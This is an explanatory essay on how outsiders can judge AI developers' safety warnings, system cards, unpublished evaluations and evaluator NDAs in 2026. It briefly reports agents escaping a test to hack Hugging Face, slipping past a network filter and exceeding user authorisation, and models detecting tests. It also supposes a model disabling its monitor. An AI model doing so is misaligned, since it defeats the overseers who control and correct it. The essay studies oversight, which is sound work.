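# AI developers' safety warnings, commercial claims and unpublished evaluations: how outsiders can weigh them

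## What developers publish about a model and what they keep back

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each released a new flagship AI model in November 2026, eight days apart. Both companies told customers that their model set records, and both told the public that it had abilities, above all in breaking into computers, that called for special precautions. They backed these claims with test results, but many of the tests are private. Neither company lets the general public use its model with the safeguards loosened, when those abilities are strongest. Outsiders who want to judge the claims have to start with the documents the companies publish.

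### Launch day

A launch starts with an announcement on the developer's website, written for potential customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one) alongside scores comparing the models with rivals. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way so that testers can compare models on the same work. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost.

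Developers may also brief journalists. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

In a system card, a developer reports its tests of a model's capability, safety and safeguards, which are the filters, refusals and access rules that should stop misuse. OpenAI introduced its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a "detailed report of the work we did". Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has sections on biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up the making of better models) and safeguards. System cards mainly interest researchers, regulators and the security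 staff of large customers, but reporters also draw on them. The morning after the GPT-6.2 card came out, EconoTimes published *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Cards vary widely in depth. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who reviews them at length, calls Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops" and, in *GPT 5.5*, found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" by comparison. Cards can also change after publication. On 22 September, nineteen days after launch, OpenAI (2026) noted in the GPT-6 Astra card's change log that it had corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

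Some developers publish other documents alongside the card. OpenAI released a plain-language page with GPT-6 Astra, *Safety overview* (2026), for readers who won't open the card. Anthropic writes separate risk reports, which argue for the company's overall judgement of danger. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The card gives only a sentence or so of argument for the change and refers readers to the company's August 2026 Risk Report for the reasons.

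A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer commits in advance to certain tests and precautions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with one in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice give theirs to the EU AI Office, a regulator, so a developer can satisfy the authorities without making its framework public.

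### How the tests work

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work with the model on a demanding project involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

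Whether such a result counts as alarming depends on the developer's capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set beforehand at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new ones. OpenAI uses the same scale for every field of risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model as one that could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and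 self-improvement, according to a passage from the card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

These levels are less firm than they sound. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also the source of the bacteriophage figures above, Mowshowitz agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. Anthropic has published no such number. When a threshold is defined only in words, the developer decides, after seeing the scores, whether they meet it.

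A model's scores depend on elicitation, the tester's effort to draw out its best performance. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a careless tester can measure the refusals and miss what the model is able to do. To avoid this, Anthropic tested a variant of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training in a simulated covert influence campaign, one of the tests for the model's *System Card* (2026).

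A harness is the software around a model in a test. It provides tools and memory, handles retries and feeds results back to the model. In November OpenAI described an automated research system built around GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. The system flagged 2,308 possible problems in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. It reproduced 1,724 of them and turned 948 into working attacks. These results, reported in Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* (2026), came from the model and harness together, and the model would be unlikely to match them in a plain chat window.

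Outside evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test a model or review the developer's evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, three of them tested the underlying model: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body; METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do; and Frontier Design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on tests by AISI and by Apollo Research.

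Evaluators who see private material often sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, describes one possible arrangement in which a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a restrictive NDA, and the rest never see them. At present each developer negotiates its own contracts, and the public rarely learns the terms.

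### Four grades of openness

Claims about a model can be sorted into four grades by how much of the evidence outsiders can examine. Each grade is illustrated with an example from autumn 2026.

1. A result that anyone can reproduce or check. In its public security bulletin of 27 October for version 159 of the Firefox browser, Mozilla credits OpenAI's researchers with finding several of the flaws that the new version repairs, as Playtech reports.
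2. A published result on a private test or a private model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, which it opens directly only to organisations it has approved, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a test that Anthropic ran itself.
3. A result vouched for by an outsider with private access. AISI gave GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, the task of obtaining an administrator's encrypted password on a simulated company network, and the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays The Guardian.
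4. A bare assertion. Anthropic passes on the statement of a security firm, which it does not name, that every other leading model the firm tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found.

The numbers rank only openness. AISI's account of a test that nobody else can run may well be more credible than a developer's own table of results, because AISI has no model to sell.

Even in the Firefox case, outsiders can check only part of what OpenAI claims. Its full claim is that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws, which Mozilla rated as high-severity (figures from Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*). The bulletin confirms that real flaws existed and that people at OpenAI reported them. Outsiders must rely on OpenAI to learn how much of the finding the model did, how much its users did, and how many false alarms they discarded. They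 also can't repeat the search, because OpenAI lets only vetted customers use the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* described independent verification as limited so far.

All 1,829 vulnerabilities in the test behind Anthropic's 89.6% were already public. If descriptions of them were in the models' training data, part of the score is memory, and an outsider who has neither the test nor that data cannot tell how much. Chance does not explain the lead of 8.3 points over Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. With 1,829 items, the 95% confidence interval, the range of scores one would expect on other sets of similar questions, extends only about 1.4 points either side of the score. Luck matters more on a small test, where a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval from 74% to 89%.

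### Why developers keep things back

There are good reasons not to publish everything. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), makes openness the default and sets out exceptions. To find out whether a model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, a tester may need detailed questions with correct answers, which would themselves serve as a manual. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") would likewise show others how to do it.

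Publishing a test can also ruin it. Developers train models on internet text, so a published test's questions and answers may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well on material they were trained on. Evaluators call this contamination. They usually guard against it with a held-out set of test problems, keeping the answers, and sometimes the questions, from the developer. ISED's guide warns that holding back a small sample is not enough, because a developer can generate new practice material from the public part. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-6 Astra. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known flaws, and found two previously unknown flaws in an internal test designed to avoid contamination.

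Developers also keep some information back for security. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber, with proposed repairs, to the people who maintain the affected software. Publishing such findings before the repairs are in place would help attackers. Developers also withhold information to protect trade secrets. OpenAI says only that the training data for GPT-5.6 came from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. Competitors learn almost nothing from this, and neither do outsiders who want to know whether a benchmark was in the data.

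All these reasons can be sincere and the evidence can still be weak. From outside, a result that a developer withholds because it is hazardous looks exactly like one that it withholds because it is unimpressive. Brundage and colleagues, who accept that many details ought to stay confidential, point out that public information seldom shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether anyone "softened or withheld" negative findings. When a developer publishes some results and holds back others according to what they show, the practice is selective disclosure. (ISED uses the same phrase in a benign sense, for leaving out details that would help an attacker.)

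The guide offers a partial way to tell the two apart. It lists what evaluators should report even when the test material must stay secret: the test's purpose, an outline of the method, the model's version and settings, the statistical uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. If the dataset is secret, they can still describe how they built and validated it, and perhaps add invented examples. Hardly any of this would help someone make a weapon. If a developer cites biological hazard but also omits the margin of error, or who paid for the test, the hazard does not explain the omission. Claims of trade secrecy are harder to assess, because a company can apply them to almost any detail, including model settings.

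### Able, dangerous, safe enough to sell

On 9 June 2026, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a web page, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 was the best model on nearly all the benchmarks the company had tried, that without safeguards people could misuse it to cause serious damage, and that the company had "made [it] safe for general use". Readers can easily treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence.

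A few well-documented successes in tests can establish that a model is able to do something. Failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may not have drawn out the model's full ability. The 12 successes out of 12 in AISI's test are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra, without its cyber safeguards, can break into a network like the one AISI built.

Calling the model dangerous also implies that people who mean harm can get hold of it, that it takes them further than the tools they already have, and that the defences they face will fail. AISI's test gives mixed evidence about those defences. The simulated network lacked cloud services, real users and security staff watching for intruders, any of which might have made an attack harder, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it was probably better defended than many real company networks. A threshold rating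 doesn't always show that a model is dangerous, since a developer may apply one as a precaution. In a 2025 passage preserved by ConductAtlas, a tracker of changes to company web pages, OpenAI treats a model as High in biology while conceding that it has no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm.

"Safe enough to sell" is a claim about a product, meaning the model together with its safeguards and the rules on who may use it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable sends questions on certain risky topics to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In Mythos, which is open to a small group of approved users, Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards. This partly explains a change that puzzled observers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model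 for general use* (2026) noted that in under three months Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model to selling a public version. The change is consistent if the new safeguards work, and outsiders can partly test whether they do because the product is on sale. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, told Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* that he gave Fable 5 real, authorised hacking work over many turns and it sent every turn to Opus 4.8. In the same article Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, predicted that even a lazy attacker would get past the safeguards. The poor record of earlier safeguards supports his prediction, and O'Reilly's one early test cannot rule out a method that somebody finds later.

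The press can also blur the distinction between a model and the product built on it. In November, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* told banks that cyber capabilities OpenAI had restricted to approved teams two weeks earlier were now on open sale in GPT-6.2. That fairly describes the underlying model. But OpenAI's answer, according to UNIAN, was that the public product has stricter limits and that customers who want its cybersecurity functions must pass a separate check.

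A developer that calls a product "safe enough" has decided how much risk is acceptable. Readers could test that decision only against a stated limit, such as a maximum probability of a given harm. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve safety frameworks on how well they define such a limit, and every company scored below 25%. The typical framework relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

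## Why a developer calls its model both dangerous and the best available

The ability that makes a model dangerous is often the reason customers buy it. A model that finds unknown flaws in a browser can help the browser's maker repair them or a criminal exploit them. When OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers because of its power, it also tells security teams that the model works. An employee could draft the same warning solely to protect the public or solely to win orders.

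A claim that safeguards are adequate more clearly serves the developer's interests. When Anthropic declared Fable 5 safe for general use, it gave customers a reason to buy the product and regulators a reason to leave it alone. A false alarm may at least make people more careful, but false reassurance benefits nobody outside the company. Readers should therefore ask for stronger evidence that the safeguards work than that the model is dangerous.

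### What each audience rewards

Customers mainly want capable models. Wang and Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, that Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive its customers' usage, and so its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Many of its customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, so Anthropic can lose revenue quickly if it falls behind a rival. A model's dangerous abilities attract some buyers, such as security teams, but worry the rest, who need to hear that the safeguards work.

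Investors like capable models because they promise growth, but they see danger mostly as a drawback. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said that misbehaving models raise an immediate question about whether AI companies can keep expanding (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026)). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares for this reason.

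The warnings did not keep buyers away from Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In November Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83. That was above its target range of $70 to $78, and the shares closed 17% higher on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors' estimates of the company's value had fallen from as much as $2 trillion in early October to around $1.2 trillion, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* links the drop to a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares, not to the warnings.

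A developer that warns regulators its product could cause a catastrophe invites rules and delays, but rules can also help a large company, which can afford to comply more easily than a small one. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to steer regulators for the company's own benefit. Assurances about safeguards, by contrast, support the case for leaving matters to the company.

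Developers also compete for researchers, many of whom want to work on the most capable models and fear what those models may do. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, which describes the offering to investors, that concern about catastrophic risk exists "within our organization". A company that denied the danger would have trouble hiring and keeping such people, some of whom have issued public warnings.

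The general public is the audience a developer has most reason to reassure. According to an article in The New Republic, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude then push for it at work. Alarm could put those people off. Anthropic also lists public backlash after an accident, even one caused by another company's model, among the threats to its business.

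### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI made both kinds of claim about a model long before it sold a chatbot. On 14 February 2019, in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, it announced GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI reported record results on seven of eight standard tests of language modelling. It also said it would not release the full model, for fear of malicious use.

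The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. OpenAI published a research paper and a version about a twelfth of that size, but held back the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. To show how fluent GPT-2 could be, OpenAI published a news story the model had written about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and disclosed in a label that it had taken ten tries.

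Critics objected that OpenAI was asking people to believe its claims while withholding what they needed to check them. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of spreading hype and fear and obstructing reproducible science. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, mocked the press coverage in a blog post titled *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*.

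OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, in May and August, and the full model on 5 November 2019. By then, withholding the model offered little protection, because in August two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In its November announcement OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Readers in a survey had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August.

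Nine months without visible misuse is weak evidence that the model was harmless, because OpenAI had few ways to see how people used it, and for most of that time only the smaller versions were public. Machine-written spam and fake articles did become a nuisance some years later, with far stronger models. The kind of harm OpenAI described was real, but this model was probably too weak to cause much of it.

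The episode does not settle the question of motive either. OpenAI was a non-profit in February 2019 and had no customers. But it set up a profit-making arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Three people who signed the February announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

### Alarm as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. In his essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, he argued that academics and journalists took companies' boasts at face value and merely turned the promised benefits into threats.

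Later writers applied the idea to the companies themselves. Brian Merchant argued in his 2023 column *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be* that apocalyptic talk helped OpenAI sell software to businesses, which would not want to miss out on anything so powerful. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna treat those who predict doom and those who promote AI as closely related, since both assume that the technology is nearly all-powerful.

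The suspicion grew as the companies neared stock market listings. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC she was shocked by the warnings from Anthropic's staff in September 2026, but said some of this might be publicity before a listing (reported in Dagens PS, *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*).

The people who give these warnings may be sincere even if, as the advertising argument suggests, the warnings help sales. Several of them held these views before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, while he was at Google. Anthropic's founders say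 they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

Albergotti disputed Sacks's charge and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The early record supports him, but it doesn't show whether a particular test result in 2026 is alarming. Sincere people can also profit from their beliefs. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but still calls the company hypocritical, because it benefits from framing safety as a problem while it continues to build AI.

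Another reply is that advertisers don't normally ask governments to regulate their product. The strength of this reply depends on the regulation. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, has argued that the system the big AI companies propose amounts to self-regulation, which would be little burden to them. But the warnings have lost them goodwill in Washington. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and Altman and Elon Musk agreed, President Trump called the concerns "a hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

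A claim can be useful to its maker and also true. A drug company profits when people believe that a disease is serious, and the disease may well be serious. But because the company profits, its word alone should persuade people less. Suppose, for illustration, that developers warned about nine in ten dangerous models and, because warnings help sales, about six in ten harmless ones. A warning would then be 1.5 times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless (0.9 divided by 0.6), a figure called the likelihood ratio. Someone who had put the odds of danger at 1 to 4, a 20% chance, would raise them only to 1.5 to 4, or about 27%.

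### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic explains on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that a trust of financially disinterested people can elect most of the company's board. A single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other questions. Outside shareholders can never outvote the founders, so their main ways to pressure the company are selling their shares or refusing to buy more.

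The section on risks takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are normal in such documents (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But Anthropic also warns that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them, weaponise them or give them a high degree of autonomy (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* gives the full wording). Wang and Soni found that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might lead to human extinction.

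Anthropic's commercial case in the same filing depends on the abilities that make its warning plausible. Its revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reported from a draft that Anthropic told investors to expect "Powerful AI", which would outdo top human experts in almost every intellectual field and work for weeks with little or no human help. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic describes this autonomy as something that makes the risks worse.

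Anthropic was more cautious in describing its safeguards in its IPO filing than on its product page in June. The filing describes strict guardrails and programmes that limit access to trusted users (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*), but Anthropic says it can give "no assurance that our efforts will be successful" (quoted in Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). It also concedes that models may detect when someone is testing them, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

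That admission is relevant to every evaluation in a system card, but a customer who read only the June announcement would have seen no hint of it. Companies can be sued over what they omit from a prospectus, so they have a reason to mention weaknesses there that they leave out of a sales page. Where the two differ about safeguards, the prospectus is the better source.

Some people think Anthropic exaggerates. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the AI companies' fears a "distraction", and Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a reaction to Chinese competition. These critics have their own interests, since Nvidia would sell developers fewer chips in a slowdown and Chinese companies make competing models. Their remarks, as Tom's Hardware reports them, don't cite any test of a model.

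Others complain that the filing understates the danger. Mowshowitz read the S-1 and found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", treated the problem of controlling models as ordinary engineering, and made itself sound less willing to pay for safety than it is. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and the company claims that it will lose to rivals if it fails.

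He has a good case on the wording. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. A statement that advanced systems "could" pose such risks is mild by comparison. This is partly because a company writes a prospectus to tell investors what might reduce the value of their shares, and Anthropic often ends its descriptions of disaster by saying that it could harm the business.

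Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects to this kind of risk disclosure in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), because the filing covers how harms might affect Anthropic and leaves out much of how they might affect everyone else. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing their skills. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation".

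### Costly signals

An action can be better evidence of belief than words if it would be too burdensome for someone who did not believe what they say. Such an action is called a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where an employer can infer something about a worker's ability from a degree because less able people find it harder to get one.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that delays a model. Let C be the cost of the delay. Let B be everything the company gains for itself, including good publicity, avoided lawsuits and a better product later. Let H be the value it places on preventing harm to other people. A developer that doesn't believe its own warning will delay only if C is less than B, while one that does believe it will delay if C is less than B + H. Outsiders can therefore use a delay to distinguish the two only when C is between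 B and B + H, because both would delay if C were less than B.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed real accidents, which makes B large. In July a swarm of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

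A company that cared only about money might well have done the same, because the developer's software had already attacked another business and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and government intervention. The cost of stopping a training run is hard to estimate from outside, since the company can use some of the idle machines to serve paying customers.

The September pause was broader. An agent in training had slipped past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would halt all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This pause, too, followed a failure that any management would have wanted to contain.

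Within days OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what users authorised, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new model.

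The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had sped up after GPT-6 Astra, with annualised revenue at $50 billion in October and heading for $70 billion by the end of the year. If all of this growth depended on new models, and the decision set it back by a full month, annualised revenue would run almost $7 billion behind plan. The rough cost would be about $550 million for each month that the lag lasted.

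That is a lot of money, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A scandal that lowered that valuation by only 0.1 per cent would have cost it $1.25 billion. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, and business customers would have had reason to avoid it. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI took the test results seriously, but much weaker evidence that it would give up profit to protect other people, since caution may also have been the more profitable choice.

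In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, a decision that is harder to explain by profit. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a national security risk. Anthropic now warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan. The refusal may have pleased its staff and some customers, but the company could not have counted on that to cover the loss. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic will accept a financial loss to limit what people do with its models, though it has little bearing on whether the models might escape human control.

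In the same month, Anthropic made its safety warnings less likely to oblige it to pause development. Its safety framework had promised a pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. The new version, in force from 24 February, removed that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change lost the company some trust, but Anthropic no longer faced having to stop while rivals released new models.

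A company that believed its warnings could also have dropped the promise to stop, reasoning that if it paused alone, a less careful developer would take the lead. Dropping the promise is therefore little evidence about Anthropic's sincerity, but it does make the company's later warnings weaker signals. Anthropic previously had to stop if it declared a model too dangerous for the available safeguards, and now it can continue after such a declaration unless it is well ahead of its competitors.

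In September, ten days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS reports that the company said his call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, not the models available at the time. That makes the release consistent with the essay, but it also means that the call had not yet required Anthropic to give anything up. Wang and Soni note that the draft prospectus contained no figure for spending on safety. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July.

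According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in the final S-1 that it will not slow down alone. But it did accept one of the essay's proposals without waiting for its rivals, agreeing to have outside evaluators work inside the company. This is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. A developer whose private results match its public claims has little to fear from the evaluators, but they could expose one that exaggerates. The risk of exposure depends on what the evaluators' contracts allow them to publish.

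## What the confidentiality agreements say

On 19 November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators in the appendix to a post on its website, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company called the excerpts illustrative. They probably come from more than one agreement, because two of the three call the evaluator the "Supplier", while the third refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party". The third contains the most useful exceptions, and an evaluator working under the "Supplier" wording may lack some of them.

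### Clause by clause

An evaluator that tests an unreleased OpenAI model must treat everything the model produces as confidential. The definition of confidential information includes "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and any work the evaluator created or discovered by using them. For example, if a model's output describes how it would avoid its monitors, both the output and the evaluator's note that the model produced it are confidential.

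A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date, so some results can stop being confidential when a model is released. But the definition also covers versions and snapshots (copies saved during training), and evaluators often test copies that are never released. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave them early snapshots as well as near-final models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. OpenAI also supplied "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful. These are the best versions for finding out what a model can do, but results from them can stay confidential even after the public model is released.

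The evaluator's own work product is confidential too, which would cover its scores, notes and draft report. The evaluator may use this material only to do its job for OpenAI, so it could not warn another developer whose model might share a flaw it found. It does have a right to use the work for non-commercial research and academic publication, provided it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission and submits the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer, so OpenAI could block a report by not replying. It also lists no grounds for refusal and provides no appeal.

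The terms of the agreement are themselves confidential. An evaluator that thinks they are too strict cannot quote them in its defence, and readers cannot learn from its report whether the developer could have stopped publication. Epoch AI, which built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI's money, could not at first name its funder. OpenAI made part of the terms public by publishing the excerpts, but outsiders still can't tell what else the contracts contain or who has negotiated better terms.

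There are three main exceptions. Information stops being confidential two years after OpenAI discloses it, unless it is a trade secret, which stays confidential for as long as it remains one. A researcher may publish non-commercial results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. An evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure, seeks confidential treatment and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

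The exception for public models isn't fully consistent with the "Supplier" wording, under which all work product needs approval. In answer to a questionnaire, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need no approval if they test the released model independently. That is reassuring, but an evaluator whose contract contains only the stricter wording would be relying on this answer rather than on the contract.

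### One bad result

Suppose an evaluator tests a snapshot of an OpenAI model three weeks before launch and finds that in 6 of 40 runs the model switched off the software monitoring it. The excerpted terms would allow the evaluator to report this only to OpenAI. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body when a model exceeds OpenAI's threshold for unacceptable risk. Unless a law requires a report, the authorities would hear of the result only if OpenAI chose to tell them.

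OpenAI might retrain the model and fix the problem. The result would then apply to a version that nobody will use. OpenAI has the final say on its system cards, so it could choose whether to mention the episode. If it didn't, readers wouldn't know that the model had once disabled its monitor or how OpenAI had stopped it.

If OpenAI launched without a fix, the evaluator could submit a report for approval. OpenAI might approve it in full or with cuts. If OpenAI refused, the evaluator would have to keep the result secret and, on a cautious reading of the contract, the refusal too. The public would see a launch and perhaps the evaluator's name in a list of testers, just as it would if the evaluator had found nothing or run out of time. Sometimes the evaluator prefers not to publish, which OpenAI says is true of some testing by the British and American governments' AI institutes.

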